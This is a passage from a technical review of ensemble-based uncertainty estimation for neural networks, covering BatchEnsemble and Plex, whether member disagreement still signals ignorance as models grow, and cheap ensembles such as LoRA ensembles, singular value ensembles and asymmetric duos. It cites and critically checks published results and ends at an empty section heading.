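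The paper gives a mathematical reason for the lack of variety. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one. Independently trained networks would almost never have that relationship, so BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight settings open to a deep ensemble. The measured disagreement is better evidence than this argument, because even a tiny fraction of the possible weights could include networks that make very different predictions.

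The experiment also used small networks without pretraining. Wen and colleagues had found BatchEnsemble competitive with deep ensembles, but they used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. The 2026 paper attributes most of the discrepancy to this difference in scale. It also suggests, without having tested this directly, that the larger networks' capacity explains much of the performance Wen and colleagues reported in 2020.

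*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* reached a more favourable conclusion using tabular data and time series. In one test, the researchers removed the most extreme values of two features from the training data and tested on those cases. The typical error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54 for a single network, but only to about 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble. However, the variance between members, which can warn of such a shift, rose by only 0.072 for BatchEnsemble, compared with 0.385 for the deep ensemble.

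### What explains Plex's gains?

As shown earlier, averaging improves the Brier score by exactly the variance between members. If BatchEnsemble's members are nearly identical in large pretrained models too, averaging can't explain much of Plex's improvement, and the individual members must have become better. No metric in the Plex suite measures disagreement between members, so its scores can't establish whether this happened, but several results suggest it did.

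The clearest come from the language models. The table below gives results for T5 Base on three kinds of shifted or unfamiliar text.

| Method | New genres (selective prediction) | Unsupported requests similar to known ones (AUROC) | News-site comments (prediction score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.959 | 0.877 | 0.820 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.831 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.884 | 0.817 |
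| Gaussian-process layer | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.818 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.973 | 0.909 | 0.810 |
| Plex (BatchEnsemble and Gaussian process) | 0.973 | 0.890 | 0.816 |

A deep ensemble barely improved on the plain model, probably because all its members started from the same pretrained weights. BatchEnsemble did clearly better on the first two tasks, which would be unexpected if it worked mainly by imitating a deep ensemble. Its results are closer to those of dropout, which also varies the signals inside the network, so the benefit may come from training the network with such variation. But BatchEnsemble did worse than the plain model on the news-site comments.

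The vision results fit this explanation. When Tran and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on a few examples, the choice of pretraining method changed accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and BatchEnsemble was among the best. This suggests that BatchEnsemble had improved the pretrained features. However, larger models may also have had more varied members than the small networks tested in 2026.

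Plex's heteroscedastic last layer seems to account for a good part of its gains in vision. When CIFAR-10 images served as the unknown classes for a CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC was 0.929 for the plain Large model and 0.954 for Plex. Adding only the heteroscedastic layer, and only during fine-tuning, gave 0.948. On the retinal tasks, a model with just that layer did at least as well as Plex at rejecting uncertain cases.

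A better detection score can improve detection more than all of Plex's additions. With the Mahalanobis score instead of plain confidence, the AUROC on the same CIFAR test was 0.982 for the plain model and 0.984 for Plex. However, the Mahalanobis score takes longer to compute as the number of classes grows, and Tran and colleagues wanted a model that needs no special score. Plex is therefore more convenient than a plain pretrained model for detecting new classes, but not much better at it.

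### Later benchmark suites

Plex tested each model's uncertainty estimates on the tasks that model was fine-tuned for. *URL* (2023) is a benchmark of how well a pretrained model's uncertainty estimates transfer to other data along with its features. The methods it tests include SNGP and a small added network that learns to predict the classifier's loss on each input.

More recent suites focus on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Their answers can depend on the question's wording, which Plex did not test. *PARC* (2025) varies the prompts, for example by negating the question, and gives each model a reliability score from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). Zero corresponds to the accuracy of random guessing, which makes tests of different difficulty easier to compare. Without this correction, the models looked more accurate on the negated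 questions than on the originals in one dataset.

Averages over a test set also don't show how a shift can change individual answers. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the probabilities of the answer options for the same image before and after corruption. Corruption makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. These changes partly cancel out, so overall accuracy can drop only slightly even when many answers change.

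Another problem specific to these models is that they can answer a question about an image without relying on it. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) tests confidence on six datasets, including medical images, financial charts and open-ended questions, and checks calibration separately on samples where the image makes no difference. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) distinguishes between uncertainty that comes from the image or the text alone and uncertainty that involves both. Plex had no equivalent, because each of its models took only one kind of input.

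*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 models from four families and examines whether extra reasoning before answering makes them more robust. One of its two test sets has only 532 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The paper mainly compares models as their developers released them, so it can show which hold up best, but not whether adding an ensemble or a Bayesian method would improve them.

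## Does disagreement between members still signal ignorance in large models?

Members of an ensemble can agree because they have all learned the right answer, or because they compute such similar functions that they would agree on almost any input. Disagreement is a useful warning of ignorance only if members usually agree because they are right, and some researchers suspect that as networks grow, similarity becomes the main reason. An ensemble of large models might then agree confidently on wrong answers for shifted inputs.

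Early evidence from language models was encouraging. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles* (2022), a workshop study, tested ensembles on a string task, arithmetic and question answering, with inputs that became steadily less like the training data. Taking disagreement into account gave better uncertainty estimates than a single model's likelihood. However, averaging usually improves on a single model, so the gain may not have come from disagreement itself.

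### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2025) proposed in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* why large networks might agree too much. Each layer of a wide network sums over many units, so the network may already act as an average of many smaller subnetworks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and averages over many networks tend to be alike.

The effect is easy to show when the inner ensembles are real ones. Take $S$ groups of $M$ separately trained networks and average the predictions within each group. As $M$ grows, every group's average approaches the same expected prediction. If the variance between single networks on some input is 0.08, the variance between averages of eight networks is 0.01. The disagreement among all $SM$ networks, measured as mutual information, splits into two parts:

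$$\text{MI}_{\text{all networks}} = \text{MI}_{\text{between groups}} + \text{MI}_{\text{within groups}}$$

When networks are averaged in larger groups, more of their disagreement is within groups and less is between them. The networks and their overall average stay the same, but anyone who sees only the group averages can no longer measure most of the disagreement.

Kirsch first demonstrated this with small networks fitted to four points from a sine curve. As he increased the group size from 1 to 64 networks, disagreement between groups fell, even far from the training points. He then divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of various sizes, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. With larger groups, disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers shrank, and detection of those photographs became slightly worse. Kirsch considers the decline large enough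 to cancel the best detection methods' advantage over simple baselines.

This second test somewhat exaggerates the effect because the total is fixed at 24 networks, so larger groups leave fewer groups to compare. The variance measured among $S$ outputs is on average $(S-1)/S$ of the true variance, so going from 24 groups to two would roughly halve the measured variance even if the groups stayed equally different. Most of the decline should still be real, since averaging twelve networks divides the variance by twelve.

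### Wider networks on digits and clothing

To test whether a single wide network behaves like one of these groups, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on the MNIST digits and made both hidden layers up to 128 times wider. He used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as the out-of-distribution data.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC from disagreement | AUROC from entropy |
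|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement between members on clothing fell by half in the wider networks, although they were trained on no more clothing than the narrow ones. This is the clearest evidence that disagreement can fall even when the networks have learned nothing more about the inputs.

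Yet disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better as the networks widened, because it fell even faster on the digits. It was about 6 times as high on clothing as on digits for the narrowest networks and about 12 times as high for the widest. Disagreement therefore remained useful for ranking inputs, but its absolute level became less informative. A threshold chosen for an ensemble of narrow networks could miss unfamiliar inputs when applied to an ensemble of wider ones, so users would need to choose a new threshold for each model size.

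Two other features of the table count against a strong reading of the result. Disagreement on clothing stopped falling at 32 times the original width, whereas Kirsch's hypothesis suggests it should keep falling. At every width, the entropy of the averaged prediction detected clothing slightly better than disagreement did. This second result fits Abe and colleagues' finding that the members' own uncertainty accounts for most of the extra disagreement on naturally shifted images.

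The improvement in detection may not carry over to harder data, though. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who found the same loss of disagreement in 2024, saw detection get significantly worse when they trained similar networks on CIFAR-10.

### Trying to recover the hidden disagreement

If a wide network is an average of subnetworks, those subnetworks should be separable. Kirsch trained ten masks for one MNIST network at 64 times the base width. Each mask kept only some rows and columns of every weight matrix, and the training rewarded masks for classifying digits well and differing from one another.

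The ten sub-models extracted from one network had a disagreement of 0.086 on clothing, about three quarters of the 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of that width. But the figure for networks only four times the base width was 0.192, so the method did not recover the disagreement that widening had removed. It also didn't help detection, since the entropy of the extracted ensemble's prediction gave an AUROC of 0.838, slightly below the 0.843 from the original network's entropy. The training rewarded different masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement instead of uncovering it.

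Kirsch used a simpler method for pretrained image models, which normally average their features over all regions of an image before classifying it. He removed that step, obtained a separate prediction for each region, and treated the regions as ensemble members. He then measured how closely their disagreement tracked the log loss on ImageNetV2, using a covariance where higher is better. For a 152-layer residual network, disagreement among 49 regions scored 0.203, compared with 0.144 for the original model's entropy. For MaxViT, a type of vision transformer, disagreement among 256 regions scored 0.211, compared with 0.228 for entropy. Temperature scaling helped the unmodified residual networks more than the ensembles extracted from them.

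Kirsch calls these results mixed but promising and acknowledges that they don't prove his explanation. Predictions from different regions of one photograph can also differ because the regions show different things, such as a dog and the grass around it. More importantly, he did not train several large pretrained models and check whether agreement increases with model size. His evidence that disagreement fades between separately trained networks comes from the small MNIST networks.

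### How fast does disagreement shrink?

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked whether the average disagreement $U$ on a fixed test set follows a power law,

$$U \propto N^{\gamma},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples or, in other experiments, the number of weights. In simple statistical models whose parameters the data can pin down, disagreement falls in proportion to the number of examples, so $\gamma = -1$ and ten times the data leave a tenth of it. With $\gamma = -0.2$, ten times the data leave 63%.

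The experiments covered Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of five and ten networks, Gaussian approximations of the posterior, and samplers that treat only the first one or two layers as uncertain. The models included residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and downscaled ImageNet images, and a small language model trained on modular addition.

Disagreement followed a power law in the amount of data for nearly all of these combinations, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images as well as ordinary test images. The exponent varied with the method, the architecture and even the learning-rate schedule, so no single value was typical. On CIFAR-100, disagreement fell fastest for deep ensembles. Rosso and colleagues concluded that even large datasets are usually too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible, and that having a lot of data is therefore no reason to abandon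 Bayesian methods.

The power laws are less certain than this conclusion. Many of the CIFAR experiments used only four training sets, containing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, and most smooth declines look like a power law over a fourfold range. The best support comes from a toy problem with two classes of points in the plane. The training sets ranged from 100 to a million points, and a trend fitted to the smaller sets predicted the results for the larger ones well.

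In one exception, disagreement rose with more training data when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. They suggest that flatter regions contain a wider variety of functions. More data should reduce ignorance, so disagreement here must have reflected the training method as well as ignorance.

Results on model size were also inconsistent. In Vision Transformers with dropout, disagreement fell as the models grew, but slowly, with every exponent smaller than 0.2 in magnitude. In residual networks with 12 to 60 million weights, disagreement stayed flat with dropout and rose with IVON, an optimiser that performs variational inference during training. None of these experiments used deep ensembles, so they don't directly test Kirsch's claim.

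### Fine-tuned language models

The experiment closest to current practice used Phi-2, a pretrained language model. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. They then applied a Laplace approximation to those matrices. On two tasks, including recognising duplicate questions, disagreement stayed flat regardless of how much of the task's data they used.

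Their explanation is that the pretraining data vastly outnumber the fine-tuning data, so a few thousand more examples make little difference to the model's uncertainty. The method may also contribute, because the Laplace approximation covered only the added matrices, near a single solution, and left out uncertainty about the pretrained weights. The flat curves show that, with this method, disagreement gave no indication of how much the model had learned from the task's data. Separately pretrained models might still disagree more.

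### Members that agree and are wrong

Even if disagreement did not fade at all, it would still miss any mistake the members share. This point is central to the argument by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete.

In a hypothetical example, an ensemble of five networks classifies photographs of tomatoes as ripe or unripe. All the varieties in the training data turn red when ripe, so every network learns that green means unripe. The ensemble then receives a photograph of a ripe tomato from a variety that stays green. The networks assign "unripe" probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, averaging 0.96.

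The variance between members is 0.0004, so they agree almost perfectly, but the ensemble's Brier score is 1.84, close to the worst possible score of 2. The averaged prediction has a quadratic uncertainty of 0.077, and under the usual interpretation nearly all of it comes from randomness in the outcome. If the members gave the same five probabilities for an ordinary unripe tomato, the variance would again be 0.0004 but the Brier score would be 0.003, so the two cases can't be told apart from the predictions.

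Here the shared mistake comes from the training data, so adding networks with other architectures would probably not reveal it. Architecture can also cause shared mistakes if no setting of the weights represents the right answer. Jiménez and colleagues consider this cause less important for neural networks, which can represent almost any function. They put more emphasis on limited data and on regularisation, which pushes all members towards similarly simple functions.

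They also explain why shared errors get mistaken for noise. Consider a network that predicts a number $\hat{f}(x)$ and the size of the noise around it. If the true value is $f(x)$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error that the network sees is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \hat{f}(x))^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \bigl(f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr)^2.$$

A network that fits its noise estimate to these errors counts its own mistake as noise. Jiménez and colleagues showed this with a deep ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where there was almost no noise. The members all smoothed over the oscillations, so the ensemble estimated substantial noise and showed little disagreement there, even though the errors came almost entirely from the members' poor fit.

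### What different seeds leave out

Disagreement is an incomplete measure even of the errors that members don't share. A network's prediction depends on its random seed $s$ and on which training set $\mathcal{D}$ the researchers happened to collect. The total variance therefore has two parts:

$$\text{Var}\bigl[\hat{f}(x)\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\text{Var}_s(\hat{f}(x) \mid \mathcal{D})\bigr]}_{\text{from the seed}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat{f}(x) \mid \mathcal{D}]\bigr)}_{\text{from the training data}}$$

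All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement estimates only the variance from random seeds, not the variance from the choice of training set. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 training sets for their synthetic problem and trained networks from 10 seeds on each. A normal ensemble of ten networks underestimated the combined variance.

Training each member on a random resample of the data would capture some of the second part, but in their experiments the estimates were still too low. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling made their networks less accurate, so using it to measure uncertainty more fully might make the ensemble's predictions worse.

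Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a lower bound on what the model has yet to learn, and checking for shared errors with held-out data or expert knowledge. Under distribution shift, the held-out data would have to come from the new distribution, and users often lack labelled examples from it. Disagreement isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound either, since the choice of training method can raise it, as sharpness-aware minimisation did. The paper's main demonstrations used small regression networks, so they show that shared errors can be large, but not how large they are in pretrained models.

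### Which claims conflict?

Disagreement fell as slowly with size in Kirsch's MNIST networks as in Rosso and colleagues' Vision Transformers, although Kirsch describes a collapse and Rosso and colleagues a slow decline. Making the MNIST networks 128 times wider raised the number of weights from about 53,000 to 40 million. Over that range, disagreement on images of clothing halved, which means it scaled on average as the number of weights to the power of about −0.11.

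Rosso and colleagues and Kirsch differ on whether members generally disagree less as models grow. Rosso and colleagues found that disagreement increased with model size under IVON, which is hard to reconcile with disagreement collapsing in all large models. But IVON samples networks around one solution, whereas Kirsch compared separately trained networks, so both findings could be correct for the networks studied.

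The position paper conflicts with Rosso and colleagues' suggestion to extrapolate the power laws to estimate how much data an ensemble needs before its predictions converge. An ensemble trained on a million more photographs of red tomatoes would converge and still be wrong about the green variety. Kirsch's attempt to extract hidden disagreement has the same limitation, because subnetworks taken from one trained network are likely to share its mistakes. The finding that disagreement stays above zero still supports the claim that large datasets leave some ignorance, if disagreement is roughly a lower bound on that ignorance.

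Falling disagreement between members is a problem if their shared errors shrink more slowly than the disagreement as models grow, because agreement then becomes weaker evidence that a prediction is correct. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found the opposite for language models. Disagreement fell slowly with model size, with exponents of about 0.08 to 0.20, and the estimated shared error fell faster.

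## Do cheap ensembles built on one pretrained model keep the benefit?

Few people can pretrain even one large model, so most ensembles of large models start every member from the same checkpoint (one saved set of pretrained weights) and vary only the fine-tuning. Averaging the members' predictions usually still helps, and the designs that need the fewest resources often do as well as an ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies. But much of the improvement comes from training fewer weights, which also works with a single model. Most of the evidence comes from in-distribution tests.

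### What each design costs

A language model with 7 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 14 GB, so five fully fine-tuned copies take up 70 GB. Training needs more memory because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. At 32 bits each, these averages add 56 GB per copy.

A LoRA ensemble avoids most of this by freezing the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and giving each member $m$ its own small correction:

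$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

Here $B_m$ has only $r$ columns and $A_m$ only $r$ rows. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) used $r = 8$ and corrected two matrices in each layer of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight version has 32 layers and matrices 4,096 wide, so the same method would add $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights per matrix, or 4.2 million per member, which take up about 20 MB.

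Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, train even fewer weights. They factor each pretrained matrix into $W_0 = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ and $U$ are input and output directions, known as singular vectors. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which set how strongly the layer passes a signal along each direction. All members share the frozen vectors, and each trains its own values:

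$$W_m = U \Sigma_m V^\top$$

A matrix 4,096 wide then needs only 4,096 new weights per member, plus bias terms in models that have them.

An asymmetric duo pairs the large model with one much smaller model, without copying the large one. The table compares the designs for the 7-billion-parameter model, with five members in each ensemble.

| Design | Weights trained | Storage | Computation per prediction |
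|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, fully fine-tuned | 7 billion | 14 GB | 1× |
| Full fine-tuning from five seeds | 35 billion | 70 GB | 5× |
| LoRA ensemble | 21 million | 14.1 GB | 5× |
| Singular value ensemble | about 4 million | 14 to 21 GB | 5× |
| Duo with a model a tenth the size | 7.7 billion | 15.4 GB | 1.1× |

The storage range for singular value ensembles accounts for memory that the published overhead figures leave out. Those figures count only the added weights, about 0.2% for 16 members, but storing both $U$ and $V$ takes about 50% more memory than storing the matrices they replace.

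Sharing weights saves memory but very little computation, since every member still needs its own pass through the whole network. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) measured this with 16 members built on an image model of 87 million weights. The LoRA ensemble had about one-fourteenth as many weights as 16 full copies and needed one-ninth of the memory for predictions. One pass through the training data took 1,832 seconds, compared with 1,824 for training the full copies one after another. The LoRA ensemble was over five times faster at predicting single images, but this advantage depends on the hardware having spare capacity to process all the members at once. Turkoglu and colleagues counted the same number of operations for their method as for a LoRA ensemble or separate copies.

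### Fine-tuning from different seeds

The simplest design is to fine-tune every weight several times, changing only the random seed. Seligmann and colleagues tested it in 2023 on realistic distribution shifts, alongside many Bayesian methods. They used convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet for image tasks and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, for text tasks. All results below are for shifted test data, with four or five members per ensemble.

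| Task | Accuracy, single → ensemble | ECE, single → ensemble | Log loss, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera locations | 70.8% → 75.2% | 0.140 → 0.019 | 1.51 → 1.07 |
| Land use, satellite images from other years | 51.8% → 56.9% | 0.353 → 0.128 | 3.50 → 2.14 |
| Cell images, new experimental batches | 8.3% → 12.2% | 0.262 → 0.071 | 7.20 → 5.68 |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% → 91.6% | 0.012 → 0.010 | 0.207 → 0.204 |
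| Product reviews, new reviewers | 65.5% → 65.9% | 0.067 → 0.058 | 0.815 → 0.800 |

The ensembles helped a great deal on images and hardly at all on text. The in-distribution results showed the same contrast. Log loss fell from 6.67 to 5.21 on the cell images but only from 0.755 to 0.742 on the reviews. (For the animal photographs, several ensembles' in-distribution results are almost identical to their shifted ones, which is probably an error in the paper.)

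Seligmann and colleagues suspected that the text models gained nothing because all members started from the same weights and ended in the same low-loss region. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks also shared a checkpoint, apart from a new last layer, and they gained a lot.

The paper rules out short training as a cause, since the text models received 84,000 updates on the toxic comments and the image models received 97,000 on the animal photographs. But the learning rate for text was a third of the rate for the animal photographs and a tenth of the rate for the other two image tasks. Adam's step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the text models probably moved less and had less chance to separate.

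The text models also had less to gain. A single model's ECE on the toxic comments was already 0.012, while the image models were badly overconfident. The text models made three to five passes through their data, compared with 12 to 90 for the image models. Averaging removes errors that vary between members, and lightly trained members have fewer of these errors.

The paper's results include a partial exception. One of its Bayesian methods applied variational inference to the last layer of DistilBERT. On the product reviews, an ensemble of five such models raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.9%, and lowered ECE from 0.154 to 0.105 and log loss from 0.898 to 0.748. Ensembles of this transformer can therefore help when the members are more overconfident. The variational method was also the most accurate single-model approach on text, but its extra confidence worsened log loss. On the group of toxic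 comments where models did worst, it raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.7% but also raised log loss from 1.46 to 2.19.

The paper's conclusion that ensembles "yield no benefit" for large transformers is therefore too broad. DistilBERT isn't large, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be specific to it. Mühlematter and colleagues later fine-tuned eight copies of the full BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The ensemble lowered log loss from 0.345 to 0.234 and ECE from 0.064 to 0.047, though the test data was in-distribution.

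### LoRA ensembles

LoRA usually starts with $B_m$ at zero, so every member begins as the same function. Only the random initial values in $A_m$ and the order of the training data can make the members differ. Wang and colleagues found that either source alone produced enough difference, and that data order mattered more. For networks trained from scratch, Fort and colleagues had found that random initialization mattered more.

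Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a five-member LoRA ensemble on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. In most cases the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than its average member. It also had lower log loss and expected calibration error when models trained on commonsense questions were tested on academic exam questions, but ensembling didn't prevent those models from losing accuracy on the exams. With the same number of members, the LoRA ensemble improved on a single model far more than Monte Carlo dropout did. It was also more accurate on all six sets than an ensemble that retrained only the last layer, although the last-layer ensemble had a lower log loss on four of them. The study didn't compare LoRA ensembles with ensembles of fully fine-tuned copies.

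Averaging did not make up for severe overfitting by the members. On science and mathematics questions, with 411 training examples, the LoRA ensemble got 41% right, with an ECE of 0.40 and a log loss of 4.04, whereas giving all four options equal probability would have a log loss of 1.39. A very strong penalty on the size of $B_m$ prevented such overfitting, and combining the penalty with an ensemble gave the best log loss. Stopping training very early, or penalising members for departing from the pretrained model's predictions, could eliminate the ensemble's advantage, because both keep the members alike.

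Mühlematter and colleagues did include fully fine-tuned ensembles. They used a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with 16 members in each ensemble. All the results are in-distribution. The skin images below are photographs of pigmented lesions.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Skin images: accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, fully fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.18 | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.14 |
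| Single, LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.67 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.57 |
| Full ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.75 | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.54 |
| LoRA ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.59 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.34 |

The LoRA ensemble beat the full ensemble on every measure, but a single LoRA model was already better calibrated than the ensemble of 16 fully fine-tuned models. Switching to LoRA accounts for 86% of the reduction in log loss on CIFAR-100 and 71% on the skin images, and averaging accounts for the rest. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.035 because the members were already underconfident. The main comparison omits temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the fully fine-tuned models' disadvantage in ECE.

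Averaging gave a benefit that a larger adapter did not. A single LoRA model with $r = 128$ has nearly as many trainable weights as the 16-member ensemble with $r = 8$, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 77.0% and its log loss was 0.87. Testing Abe and colleagues' argument would require comparing the ensemble with a larger pretrained model, which this experiment did not do.

The paper attributes the LoRA ensemble's success partly to greater diversity. On the skin images, its members disagreed more than the fully fine-tuned ones, which stayed closer to the pretrained weights. The Brier scores give a way to check this on other tasks, since the gain from averaging equals the variance between members. If the single models are typical of the members, the variance is:

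| Task | Fully fine-tuned members | LoRA members |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.370 − 0.284 = 0.086 | 0.286 − 0.253 = 0.033 |
| Skin images | 0.291 − 0.218 = 0.073 | 0.256 − 0.175 = 0.081 |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 0.136 − 0.112 = 0.024 | 0.148 − 0.114 = 0.034 |

LoRA members were more diverse on two of the three tasks, but much less diverse on CIFAR-100. Members that share a checkpoint can still disagree in useful ways, though LoRA doesn't reliably increase that disagreement.

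The results under shift agree with the in-distribution results. When the CIFAR-100 models were tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images as unknown classes, the AUROC was 75.6% for a single fully fine-tuned model, 79.0% for the full ensemble, 80.0% for a single LoRA model and 82.1% for the LoRA ensemble. With photographs of house numbers, the full ensemble scored 74.8%, slightly below the single fully fine-tuned model's 76.4%, and the LoRA ensemble scored 89.9%. Mühlematter and colleagues also report that the LoRA ensemble stayed more accurate and better calibrated on CIFAR images as corruption increased.

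### Singular value ensembles

A singular value ensemble is less flexible than a LoRA ensemble, because its members can rescale the directions in the pretrained weights but can't add new ones. Turkoglu and colleagues tested this method on LLaMA-2-7B with ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Method | Members | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model | 1 | 84.7% | 0.134 | 1.26 |
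| Single model, singular values only | 1 | 83.2% | 0.121 | 0.77 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 85.8% | 0.099 | 0.83 |
| Singular value ensemble | 4 | 84.9% | 0.058 | 0.47 |
| Singular value ensemble | 16 | 85.8% | 0.038 | 0.43 |

The main comparison gives the singular value ensemble 16 members and the deep ensemble three. With four members, the singular value ensemble was still much better calibrated than the deep ensemble but no longer as accurate. The paper also lists 86.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.090 for a five-member LoRA ensemble. Those figures match what Wang and colleagues published for the older LLaMA-13B, so they are weak evidence of how the two methods compare on the same model.

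The image experiments make a more even comparison because every ensemble has four members. On CIFAR-100, using a small Vision Transformer, the singular value ensemble roughly matched the deep ensemble in accuracy (85.6% against 85.4%) and had a lower ECE (0.021 against 0.039) and log loss (0.47 against 0.50). A single fine-tuned model was worst on all three measures (82.1%, 0.062 and 0.65), and the LoRA ensemble was best on all three (88.2%, 0.011 and 0.37).

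Averaging may explain little of the singular value ensemble's gain there. In one run, its members had a mutual information of only 0.007 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.110 for the deep ensemble. By Pinsker's inequality, the variance between members can't exceed their mutual information, so averaging can have lowered the Brier score by at most 0.007. Yet the score was 0.25 for a single model with trained singular values and 0.21 for the ensemble. Unless that run was unusual, the individual members must have been better than the single model, as seemed true of BatchEnsemble in Plex.

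Averaging helped more clearly on a set of flower photographs with ten training images per class. Each member normally starts with its singular values randomly changed by about 1%. Without this noise, the members stayed identical and accuracy was 90.8%. With it, accuracy was 94.8% and mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree, was 0.039. Raising the noise to 10% increased mutual information to 0.106 but cut accuracy to 76.3%, so more disagreement helps only while the members remain accurate.

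Even when ensemble members disagree little, their disagreement can still be a useful signal under shift. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images as on CIFAR-100 images for the singular value ensemble, and 3.2 times as high for the deep ensemble. Using it to detect the unfamiliar images gave AUROCs of 82.7% and 82.5%, respectively. Turkoglu and colleagues also report that the singular value ensemble was better calibrated than the deep ensemble on corrupted images, especially severely corrupted ones.

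The method depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained model. It did worst of all the methods on a network with random weights, and its advantage grew with better pretraining. Turkoglu and colleagues warn that all members can inherit the same biases from the pretrained weights.

### Pairing models with different pretraining

A duo can avoid this problem because its two models can have different architectures and pretraining data. *Asymmetric Duos* fine-tunes both models separately and combines their logits $f$ using two weights:

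$$f_{\text{duo}}(x) = T_{\text{large}}\, f_{\text{large}}(x) + T_{\text{small}}\, f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

The weights are the ones that minimise log loss on held-out data, and finding them takes seconds once both models' outputs are available. If the small model is useless, $T_{\text{small}}$ can go to zero. Equal weights don't work well, and with them very unequal pairs did worse than the large model alone.

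The tests, which included photographs from new wildlife cameras, paired four large image models with many smaller ones. In one possible pair, the large model needs 15 billion operations per image and reaches 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while the small one needs 1.6 billion and reaches 79.7%. The smallest partners did not improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it slightly. Partners that added at least 10% to the computation consistently improved accuracy, including on the newly collected ImageNetV2 images. Log loss and the Brier score followed similar trends.

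ECE hardly changed, because the researchers had already applied temperature scaling to every model. The duo improved uncertainty mainly by separating right answers from wrong ones more clearly. It still did this when the researchers kept the large model's answers and took only the confidence from the duo, so better accuracy doesn't explain all of the gain. But the weights are chosen using held-out data that match the training data, so they could be a poor choice under a shift that affects one model more than the other.

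The opposite approach is to share almost everything. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, added a small decoder to the pretrained encoder of SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, and trained it to assign a class to every pixel. They compared four methods on street scenes, indoor scenes and two out-of-domain settings:

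- Monte Carlo dropout
- a sub-ensemble, which duplicates only the last part of the network
- test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of the input
- evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output its own uncertainty

They report trade-offs between accuracy, reliability and computation, so the choice depends on how much computation a user has available. None of the four gives the ensemble members separate encoders, and the satellite-image ensembles discussed earlier have the same limit.

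### Which full ensemble do the cheap ones match?

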